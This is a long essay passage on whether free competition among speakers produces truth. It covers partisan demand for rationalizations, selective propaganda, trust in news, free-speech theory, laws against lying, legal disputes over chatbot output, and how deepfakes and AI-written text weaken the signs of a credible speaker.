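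### The marketplace of rationalizations

People cannot decide to believe something just because they want to. Nobody could make themselves believe that the moon is made of cheese in return for money, for example. Williams (2022) starts from this limit on self-deception in *The marketplace of rationalizations*. People need reasons that seem to support what they want to believe, and when many people want to believe the same thing, others can make a living by supplying those reasons.

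Williams thinks the demand comes mostly from loyalty to groups such as political parties, whose members want to believe that their side is right and deserves power. Suppliers earn money, attention or prestige. Demand rises when a scandal or a new argument threatens a popular belief, which draws in more suppliers. The most successful suppliers resemble defence lawyers, because their customers reward them for making a good case, not for finding out whether it is true.

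This explains several features of partisan media. A known lie is useless as a justification, so we would expect suppliers to rely mainly on selected true facts. American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers do give more space to Republican scandals, and those with mostly Republican readers give more space to Democratic ones. We would also expect outlets to claim to be impartial, as Fox News has done, and suppliers who do spread falsehoods to attack anyone who might correct them. The radio host Rush Limbaugh told his conservative audience that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit".

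The theory also predicts that political information can make people more confident without making them better informed. In a survey from President Clinton's first term, when the federal deficit had more than halved, moderately well-informed Republicans were more mistaken about the deficit than Republicans who knew least about politics.

Williams calls his account speculative, and much of his evidence has other explanations. People may choose outlets they agree with because they think those outlets are more accurate, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's first model. Williams replies that partisans will give something up to avoid opposing views. In a 2017 study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants gave up the chance of a larger prize to avoid reading opposing views on same-sex marriage. Their choice is hard to explain as a search for truth, though some may just have expected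 to be annoyed.

Another objection is that suppliers may create the demand. Williams accepts that partisan media can strengthen the loyalties they profit from, but he thinks polarisation mostly came first. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000. The effect is small, but a channel that only supplied excuses for existing loyalties should not have changed any votes.

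### Misleading people with other people's research

A propagandist who selects true facts can mislead even an audience with no wish to believe them. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this with computer simulations in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). The simulated scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one and share their results with one another. Policymakers do no research and hear directly from only some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results in which the better treatment happened to do worse. The scientists often settle on the right answer while the policymakers become confident of the wrong one.

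The propagandist does best when the treatments differ only slightly and the studies are small. Suppose the old treatment is known to work for 50% of patients and the new one really works for 55%. If scientists test the new one on 1,000 patients in a hundred studies of ten, it will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26 of them, and the propagandist can quote those misleading results. If they test the same 1,000 patients in ten studies of a hundred, there will be only about one such study to quote.

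Tobacco companies used this method. After research in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, American manufacturers set up a research committee, and the industry sent doctors and journalists a newsletter called *Tobacco and Health*. It reported real studies, many by independent scientists, that cast doubt on the link or suggested other causes of cancer. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

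The vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe does little against this. A doctor who looked up one of the studies would have found a competent author and a plausible result. The deception lay in the choice of which studies to show, as with the advocate's coin flips.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested what happens when partisans hear the other side. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, and in September 2020 randomly assigned 304 of them to watch its rival CNN instead, with the rest as a control group. The CNN group received $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week and took paid quizzes to show that they were paying attention (News Literacy Matters, *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes*, 2022).

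The viewers who switched learned things that Fox had covered less. According to results released in 2022, they were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe people suffer from long COVID, and 7 points more likely to support voting by post. They were 13 points less likely to agree that activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden became president. Columbia Journalism Review reports that they also came to like President Trump less and were less likely to think Fox would report it if he did something bad. Their party loyalties and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing did not change.

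Broockman and Kalla call the underlying problem "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, defines as reporting information selectively according to whether it helps the network's own side. The viewers who switched were like Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader. They knew Fox well, and watching CNN showed them what Fox left out.

The experiment is good evidence that partisans do not reject everything from an opposing source. It is also some evidence for Williams, because the Fox viewers had to be paid to watch CNN. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the effects faded. The participants had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open-minded than other Fox viewers. The experiment also did not test whether CNN viewers would have learned as much from watching Fox.

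### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons people may miss what others have to say. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear other speakers, perhaps because all their friends read the same newspaper. People in an echo chamber may hear outsiders often, but have learned from people they trust that outsiders are dishonest or malicious.

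Hearing from the other side can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose a leader tells followers that the newspapers are corrupt and will soon accuse him of fraud. When the accusation appears, followers who believed him don't count it against him, because they expected it whether or not he was guilty. They may even trust him more for having predicted it. These followers are reasoning from mistaken beliefs about whom to trust, like the two neighbours whose opinions of the *Courier* and the *Herald* drove them apart. Nguyen points out that they need not be lazy or irrational.

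Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers mainly when they come to trust someone outside. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a leading white nationalist family. At college a Jewish student invited Black to regular Friday dinners, and Black eventually renounced the movement. Better arguments alone might not have changed Black's mind, since Black had already heard plenty of criticism.

By this test, many viewers in the Fox News experiment were closer to being in a bubble. They had heard that CNN was biased, but they still learned from it. Their views on race and climate change did not change, perhaps because of deeper distrust, or perhaps just because a month of television seldom changes long-held attitudes.

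### Which failure does most harm?

Distrust of the news is common. In September 2025 a Gallup poll found that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, down from 68% in 1972. The 2025 figure was 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time. The share ranged from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary.

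Measured trust in news depends heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that 56% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, and 70% in information from local ones. Low trust is not necessarily a mistake, since some outlets deserve it. Surveys like these measure how credible people find news organisations, not how reliable those organisations are.

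*Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (2025), by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, combines the results of 67 articles on experiments that compared people's judgments of news with the facts. The experiments had about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as considerably more accurate than false news. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so they erred on the side of doubt.

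Rejecting true reports leads to many mistakes, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose a reader sees 95 true reports and 5 false ones, and believes 60% of the true reports and 30% of the false. The reader rejects 38 true reports and accepts, on average, 1.5 false ones. Believing no false reports at all would prevent 1.5 mistakes, while believing 62% of the true reports instead of 60% would prevent 1.9. Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made this argument with simulations in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* (2022). It treats all mistakes as equally harmful, although some, such as believing a false claim about a vaccine or rejecting accurate advice about it, can be fatal.

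Distrust of reliable speakers therefore probably does more damage than credulity. Motivated demand is harder to compare with either, because it affects committed partisans more than the many people who pay little attention to politics. It does part of its harm through distrust, since partisan outlets gain from teaching their audiences to reject anyone who might correct them. The Fox News experiment also suggests that demand influences what people choose to watch more than what they can learn once they are watching.

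Accurate reporting can earn some trust. In a 2025 experiment in France and Germany, Altay and colleagues paid people to follow news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. The participants learned more about current affairs, became better at telling true news from false, and trusted the news more. But the remedy cannot be more trust in everyone, because that would also have helped the publishers of *Tobacco and Health*.

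## Is the marketplace the right ideal? Disputes over its goal, its fairness and its rules

Whether a country ought to arrange public speech as a market depends partly on the factual question of whether competition leads to truth. It also depends on what free speech is for and who loses by the arrangement. Even if researchers proved that open competition among speakers leaves people slightly worse informed than a well-run licensing system would, many people would still oppose licensing, because they think adults have a right to hear what they like or that voters must be free to criticise their government.

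In *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, the legal scholar Blocher (2019) distinguishes internal from external objections to the marketplace. Internal objections accept truth as the goal but deny that competition reaches it, while external objections hold that free speech serves some other goal. Most objections from economists and psychologists are internal, so they have little force against people who never valued free speech mainly for its results.

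### What free speech is for

Blocher would keep the marketplace's concern with belief but change its goal from true belief to knowledge, which he defines roughly as justified true belief. A prosecutor who lies to convict a guilty man gives the jury a true belief, but the courts may still overturn the verdict. Blocher takes his main example from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that a traveller who guesses the right road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows the way. Socrates says knowledge is still worth more because people tend to lose true opinions unless they understand the reasons for them.

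Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents correctly believe that the lower speed limit reduced injuries, but only because the leaflet that said so was better written. In another town, 60 residents believe it because they have read the accident records, and the other 40 are undecided. More people are right in the first town, but one well-written leaflet from the other side could change most of their minds, while the 60 who read the records have a reason to resist it.

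Blocher treats knowledge as the aim of free speech, not as a condition for speaking, so he does not want the law to protect only well-founded opinions. His version of the marketplace gives more weight to the speaker's standing than Holmes's does. A doctor and a palm reader may make the same true prediction about an operation, but only the doctor gives the patient a good reason to believe it. Blocher leaves open which reasons count. This is a large gap, because he also thinks people now disagree mostly about which sources and institutions to rely on.

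The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn thought that free speech exists to serve self-government. His model, in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), was the New England town meeting, where citizens talk in order to decide something. Hearing every relevant point matters more there than letting everybody speak. The chairman may stop a tenth speaker from repeating the first nine, but may not silence a view for being false or dangerous. Meiklejohn's ideal therefore includes rules of order that a market lacks. The ideal offers a less clear reason to protect a love poem, though he later argued that literature and the arts also prepare people to vote.

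In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon based his defense of free speech on the autonomy of listeners. He argued that a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it would give people false beliefs or persuade them to do harm, because autonomous people insist on weighing reasons for themselves. On this view, banning a misleading leaflet would wrong the people it was meant for, even if the ban improved their beliefs. But a liar also interferes with their judgment, and Blocher points out that philosophers since Kant have treated lies as a threat to autonomy. Scanlon later abandoned the theory.

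Giving audiences what they want is the goal that best fits the word "market", but it is probably the least attractive one. Hazlett observes that customers' preferences determine what counts as high quality in a marketplace of ideas, as they do in a bread market. Few defenders of free speech would call a press ideal just because it told readers what they wanted to hear.

Distrust damages some of these goals more than others. In a town where nobody believes anybody, residents can still be free to speak and to judge what they hear, which is most of what Scanlon asked for. They can also hold Meiklejohn's town meeting, though voters may learn little from it. They will struggle most to acquire knowledge, because most of what people know about public affairs comes from others.

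### Unequal credibility in an open market

A marketplace of ideas can be open to every speaker and still treat some of them unfairly. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), used the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is allowed to testify and truthfully denies a charge of rape, but the white jury disbelieves him.

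Suppose a witness has a 60% chance of being reliable, but listeners put it at 10% because of her accent. By Bovens and Hartmann's figures, it would take about seven such witnesses, speaking independently, to persuade them as much as she alone should have. The injustice also harms the listeners, because they discount good evidence.

José Medina argues in *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013) that giving some speakers too much credibility matters as well, because listeners judge speakers by comparison. The jury in the novel disbelieves Robinson partly because it so readily believes his white accusers. Hazlett describes how such habits can reinforce themselves. People on the margins of a society have little reason to describe their experiences if they expect nobody to listen, and privileged people who assume that these speakers are insincere have little reason to listen.

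Low credibility is not always unjust. A resident who discounts an unsigned leaflet is responding to a real lack of evidence. Anonymity can also protect speakers from prejudice by hiding their sex, race and accent. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters published under ambiguous pen names because they expected critics to be prejudiced against women. But a pen name also hides a writer's record and motives. Requiring every speaker to give a name would therefore help listeners judge reliability, while making it easier for prejudiced listeners to discriminate.

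Fricker's main remedy is for listeners to notice and correct for their prejudices. That is good advice, but a market does little to enforce it. A newspaper whose readers underrate certain witnesses may lose sales by quoting them.

### Why mutual trust would help

Hazlett argues that trust helps a marketplace of ideas, starting with the example of a bread market. Competition makes bakers improve their bread only if better bread wins customers. It works badly if customers' tastes change unpredictably, if bakers sell ordinary bread as organic, or if people will buy only from a fellow Presbyterian. People must also expect good conduct from one another. A Presbyterian who wrongly thinks that only one bakery will serve Presbyterians will never try the others, so those bakeries cannot compete for that customer.

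In the same way, competition among ideas rewards careful speakers only if listeners are open-minded and fair, and only if speakers expect them to be. Trust here means confidence that the other person will argue honestly and consider a reply. This demands less than believing what they say, so a resident could trust a neighbour in this sense and still check all the neighbour's figures.

Hazlett acknowledges that nobody is obliged to trust anyone just because the marketplace would work better if they did. He also offers no policy for producing trust. He admits that it is unclear what a law or an institution could do when listeners misjudge honest speakers, or when speakers really are dishonest.

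The argument is also less about truth than it may seem. Hazlett accepts that fair hearings would also sharpen competition to produce sensational ideas, if the audience wants them. Trust may be replaceable too, because his political journalist needs to expect that careful work will be rewarded. A suspicious audience that checked everything would reward care just as well as a trusting one, but checking usually takes more effort than it is worth to them.

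### Markets that punish lies

People who compare speech to a market usually mean that the government should leave speech alone. But, as Joo noted, the law is stricter about honesty in business than elsewhere, so others can use the same comparison to argue for regulation.

In the English case *Gordon v Selico* (1986), the buyers of a long lease on a flat found serious dry rot after they moved in. Under English law, buyers must generally look out for themselves. These buyers had obtained no guarantee against rot, and their surveyor had lifted a single floorboard. They still won because the sellers' side had covered up the rot before the inspection, and the court treated this as fraud.

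Such rules protect the strong as well as the weak. Hewlett-Packard had expensive advisers when it bought the British software company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011, but it soon wrote off $8.8 billion of the price and accused Autonomy's managers of inflating the accounts. An English civil court found in 2022 that the chief executive, Mike Lynch, and the finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, had committed fraud.

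The law can also punish a false statement by someone who isn't selling anything. In August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, and added "Funding secured." No investor had committed the money. The share price jumped, and the American securities regulator sued. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and Musk stepped down as chairman and agreed to let the company screen some of his messages.

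These rules let people rely on one another's word before they find out whether it is true, and so help to prevent the collapse that Akerlof described in the market for lemons. Their purpose cannot be only to discover the truth, since the buyers of the flat and of Autonomy found it out for themselves. If public debate also depends on people relying on what others tell them, the comparison with markets supports some legal duty of honesty in public speech.

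Moore (2023), in *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, takes a related point from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who compared competition to a race in which each runner tries to win a prize that somebody else awards. Simmel thought laws against false advertising mainly protect honest sellers, because a seller who lies is like a runner who trips a rival. An honest leaflet writer who loses the vote to a liar has a similar complaint.

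The philosopher Seana Shiffrin reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Speech Matters* (2014). People cannot see into each other's minds, so they need sincere speech to cooperate and carry out their moral duties. She argues that lying is wrong for this reason, whatever its consequences in a given case, and that the law may in principle regulate it without violating freedom of speech. She defines a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe but presents as a belief.

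Her definition leaves out people who repeat falsehoods in good faith, which seems right. It also leaves out people who mislead with true statements, such as the campaigner who prints only the favourable accident figures. *Gordon* comes closer to that case, because the sellers deceived the buyers by hiding something. But a duty not to paint over rot is much easier to define than a duty not to leave out awkward statistics, which almost every political speech would break.

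### Who decides what is false?

Even the commercial cases were hard to decide. The English judgment against Lynch came more than ten years after the sale, and in 2024 an American jury acquitted him of criminal fraud, which requires stronger proof than a civil claim. A jury also rejected Tesla investors' claim for damages over Musk's tweet. People voting next month cannot wait years for a court to rule, and in politics the government is often a party to the argument.

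The leading American case on lies in public life is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made it a crime to lie about military medals, whether or not the liar gained anything. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

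Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, said that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. If the government could punish this lie, he saw no clear limit to the subjects on which it could punish others, and he invoked the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also thought the ordinary remedy had worked, since people had exposed and ridiculed Alvarez, and he said the government could publish a list of medal winners for anyone to check.

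The dissenters thought such lies had no value. But even they agreed that it would be dangerous to let the state punish false statements about history, social science and other matters of public concern, because the state would then be the judge of truth.

*Alvarez* is weaker evidence against honesty rules than it appears. A claim to a famous medal is unusually easy to check, so the case is a poor guide to lies that nobody can expose before a vote. Kennedy also accepted laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, where a lie causes a specific harm. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law, much like the rule in commerce, that punishes lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

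Defamation law already covers some political lies. After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News broadcast claims that Dominion's voting machines had switched votes, while some of its hosts privately dismissed them. Fox paid about $787 million in 2023 to settle Dominion's lawsuit. Moore uses the case to challenge Williams's expectation that professional standards would keep partisan journalists reasonably close to the facts. But Dominion could sue because the lie was about the company, and a lie about road injuries defames no one who could do the same.

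Two attempts to police election campaigns show how much the design of a rule matters. Ohio used to ban knowingly false statements about candidates. In 2010 an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had supported President Obama's health care law. Whether the accusation was true depended on how one read a complicated statute. Driehaus complained to a state commission, and the billboard company refused to put up the advertisement. Before the election, a panel of the commission voted two to one that there was probable cause to believe the group had broken the law. A federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in 2016.

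British law forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them. After the 2010 general election, two judges removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas, who had won by 103 votes, over campaign literature that falsely linked his opponent to violent extremists. The judges applied the rule after a full hearing. It covers a narrow class of facts and would not apply to either speed-limit leaflet.

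### The case for leaving speakers alone

In *When to Suppress Speech*, the philosopher Huemer (2022) thinks Mill exaggerated when he said that all censors assume they are infallible. A censor needs only to be confident enough that the benefits outweigh the risks. But Huemer objects that such confidence is usually misplaced. The Church suppressed the claim that the Earth moves round the Sun, communist governments banned criticism of communism, and the Nixon administration tried to silence Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. He argues that because censors have nearly always been wrong, the wish to suppress an opinion is itself evidence that one is mistaken.

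This record is somewhat selective, because people remember the censors who were wrong and don't count an ordinary fraud conviction as censorship. But the examples are more than a list of accidents, because in each case the censor had power to protect. They are strong evidence against a general power over opinion, and much weaker evidence against narrow rules that independent courts apply.

Huemer also argues that if a college silences right-wing students, they will conclude that academics cannot be trusted, rather than that their own views were wrong. They may then ignore sound academic findings on unrelated subjects. He adds that suppressing one topic leads cautious people to avoid any topic near it. He accepts that lies can beat the truth in open competition, since a liar is free to make a story as entertaining as possible. He therefore thinks that private bodies such as social media companies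 should remove deliberate lies about facts but leave sincere opinions alone, however bad. When they cannot tell the two apart, he thinks they should assume sincerity.

In *Does free speech 'inevitably' lead towards truth?*, the American free-speech advocates Strossen and Lukianoff deny that serious defenders ever promised that truth would win. They say free speech is necessary for finding the truth, but not sufficient. Strossen's example is the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Officials and experts dismissed it in 2020 and large media outlets suppressed it, but by spring 2021 it had become a hypothesis worth investigating. She also repeats a question from the legal scholar Melville Nimmer: if public acceptance is not the best test of an idea, what is the alternative, except acceptance by some smaller group? Accident records are one alternative, though they depend on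 people to keep and read them.

Lukianoff thinks the main value of free speech is that it shows people what others really think. Suppose a fifth of the town believes that the new speed limit is a scheme to raise money from fines. The belief may be false, but the council needs to know that people hold it, and banning them from saying so would hide it. This is perhaps the best argument for tolerating falsehood, because it works even if nobody changes their mind. But it assumes that speakers are sincere and that each voice belongs to a person. If one campaigner uses AI to send the council 500 letters under invented names, the council will know less about the town's opinions than before.

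### A speaker that believes nothing

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have anything like beliefs. If they have none, rules about sincerity are hard to apply to them. Huemer defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker does not believe, so even a true statement by such a machine would be a lie. Under Shiffrin's definition, the machine could never lie, because it would have no beliefs to misrepresent. Commercial law is easier to apply, because liability can depend on whether a statement misled people and what the person responsible for it knew or should have known.

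A machine without beliefs can still contribute to a debate. A thermometer has no beliefs either, but it is worth consulting because its readings track the temperature. A chatbot can also serve as Mill's devil's advocate. So if free speech exists to help listeners, whether by improving their beliefs, informing their votes or respecting their judgment, we have a reason to let them hear machines. The machine has no claim of its own if free speech exists so that people can express themselves, though a person who writes with the machine's help still has one.

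The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts a 1980s case about Blackie, a cat that performed as a talking cat in Augusta, Georgia. His owners challenged the city's demand for a business licence, and the appeals court refused to consider Blackie's freedom of speech because a cat is not a person. But *Lamont* protected people who wanted to read foreign propaganda without deciding whether foreign governments had any rights. By that reasoning, a chatbot's users may have a right to its output even if the chatbot has none.

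The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been using one of its chatbots, killed himself. She argued that a chatbot's output is not speech unless a human intends to express something. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts this with a Georgia state court ruling suggesting that chatbot output could be expressive speech. *Garcia* was the obvious chance for a higher court to decide the question, but the parties settled (Lyons 2026, *Should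 the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

Supporters of free speech protection for chatbot output appeal to the interests of the people who make and use chatbots. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites the public's right to receive ideas from any source and developers' right to make editorial choices when they select training data and set limits on what a model will say. The digital rights group EFF adds that users' instructions shape the output, so it often reflects human expression. EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots if the rules closely fit the harm. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, takes the opposing side and argues that courts should hold the companies accountable.

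Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance on this question. One pending case concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

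Constitutional protection for a chatbot's output would not settle who is liable for its false statements, because defamation law applies to protected speakers too. In 2025 OpenAI won a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, and the journalist using it had not believed its statements about Walters. A warning that makes a chatbot less credible can therefore also reduce its maker's liability.

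The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit over false statements by Google's AI tools. In July 2026 Google lost its attempt to have the case thrown out, according to *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026). Under American law a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is hard to see how a program without beliefs could know that, so the inquiry has to turn to what people at the company knew. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove malice partly through what the chatbot allegedly said about Google. But if the chatbot invented claims about Starbuck, it could have invented the ones about Google too.

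## Fabricated recordings and effortless text: what AI does to the signs of a credible speaker, from 2018

Courts may take years to work out what a chatbot's maker knew, but listeners have to judge a claim when it reaches them. They often rely on signs that used to be hard to fake. A recording was evidence that an event had happened, and a carefully written letter was evidence that its author had made an effort. People can now use AI to fabricate recordings and write polished letters with little effort, and to make a claim appear to have many supporters.

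Philosophers first worried about fabricated recordings. In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was using machine learning to put famous actresses' faces into pornographic videos. The username soon became the general word for realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that deepfakes pose a worse danger than people believing them. She starts from the role recordings play in keeping testimony honest, sometimes by exposing a lie. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

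More often, Rini thinks, the mere possibility of a recording makes people describe public events more carefully, which is why she calls recordings an "epistemic backstop". After firing the FBI director James Comey in 2017, President Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations. He had none, and many observers then believed Comey more, because an FBI director would have known that a president might be recording him.

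A recording can settle a dispute only if viewers don't have to trust whoever made it. Rini once felt that something was wrong with a nineteenth-century painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited, and a photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view. She fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the level of paintings, which are only as reliable as the painter. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). The decline would happen through a series of public quarrels over whether some damaging recording was real, with each side believing what suited it. Eventually people would stop worrying that a recording might contradict them.

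Rini argues that fake video could undermine trust in recordings even though photographs survived Photoshop. One reason is that video grips people more than still pictures do. Another is that someone who doubts a recording can no longer rely on asking for a second one from another angle, because the same software can now make both.

### What a video is worth when fakes are common

The philosopher Don Fallis explained the damage more exactly in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). On his account, a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event has happened than when it has not. Predators can infer from a coral snake's bright stripes that it is venomous. Harmless king snakes with similar stripes make that signal less informative, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Deepfakes make genuine videos less informative in the same way.

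Fallis's measure is the likelihood ratio from Bayes's rule. Suppose that a week before the speed-limit vote, a video appears online in which a councillor takes cash from a road contractor. The resident had thought it 10% likely that she took bribes. If she does, there is a 20% chance that somebody would have filmed it and posted the video. The chance that somebody would post a convincing fake is *f*, whether she is corrupt or not. The resident would then see at least one such video with probability 0.2 + 0.8*f* if she is corrupt, and *f* if she is honest.

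| Chance of a fake (*f*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she took bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 201 | 96% |
| 1% | 20.8 | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 35% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 17% |

The video looks the same in every row, and the resident may never have come across a fake. The chance that a video is fake also depends on its subject. Nobody has much reason to fake footage of a blocked drain, but several people might want to fake footage of a bribe before a vote. Video therefore loses most of its value as evidence about people whom others have strong reasons to discredit.

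In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) replies that viewers who trusted photographs were always relying partly on photographers, editors and publishers to follow rules against faking and to punish anyone who broke them. He points out that alarm about fakes is almost as old as photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits with ghosts in them, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the revolutionary Paris Commune, made by putting the revolutionaries' heads on actors' bodies. American newspapers went on printing doctored pictures for decades.

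In Habgood-Coote's account, faking news photographs became unacceptable because newspaper photographers came to see themselves as professionals who recorded facts, not because of any new camera. The word "fake" turned from a neutral name for a technique into an insult. He concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable without turning it into a different kind of evidence. He also thinks the search for detection software distracts people from repairing the news organisations they have good reason to distrust.

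This reply can be worked into the table. If a broadcaster checks its footage and fires anyone who fakes it, the chance that it would show a fake might stay at 0.1%, while the chance that one would turn up on an anonymous account rises to 5%. The resident would then be 96% confident in what the video shows if the broadcaster published it, but only 35% confident if the anonymous account did. Even if this reply is right, much of Rini's fear is justified. Recordings used to be most useful to people who distrusted the messenger, and those people now need to trust whoever publishes a recording before they can rely on it.

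Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. In 2022, he described the political deepfakes then in circulation as laughably bad, such as one of Ukraine's President Zelensky in which his head did not sit properly on his neck. By the end of 2025, anyone could type a description into Google's Veo 3 or OpenAI's Sora 2 and get a realistic clip with sound.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty speaker can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. The denial itself doesn't help viewers judge whether the speaker is guilty, because an innocent person would say the same. It can still work by convincing them that a video proves little.

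The possibility of deepfakes can do harm even when nobody has made one. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after months out of public view following a stroke. Some opponents called it a deepfake. According to Rini, the video now seems to have been genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real politician making embarrassing remarks, then saw a response that the researchers had invented. In one version, the politician called the story false and said that people can no longer know what is true. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading lies.

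False denials worked against written reports, whether politicians appealed to general uncertainty or blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. Even supporters of the other party softened somewhat. The denials were much less effective against video. Appealing to general uncertainty failed in both tests, while blaming opponents failed in February 2021 but worked in November 2022.

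The false denials did not consistently make people doubt that the scandal had happened, and generally did not lower trust in the media. So politicians may get part of the liar's dividend from supporters who accept the evidence but welcome an excuse to ignore it. This resembles Williams's market in rationalizations more than a collapse of knowledge.

A later experiment found a liar's dividend for video too. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) ran an online study in German in early 2024. They showed 182 people genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech, followed by either a written apology or a false written claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at a little over 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology, and were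 more inclined to think the video was fake.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grohmann and colleagues did not test a politician who said nothing, so the lie may have helped or the apology may have hurt by confirming that the politician was drunk. They attribute only about a sixth of the difference to people mistaking the video for a fake. On the evidence so far, video is still better than a written report for holding a politician to account, but these experiments all took place before convincing AI video was easy to make.

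An honest councillor who is the victim of a fake recording can only say that it is fake, which a corrupt one would also say of a real recording. The more often guilty politicians have made that claim, the less it will help her.

### Letters that cost nothing

Written text never proved anything in the way a recording did, but the effort behind it could be informative. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). His main example was education, which may help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it shows a quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality.

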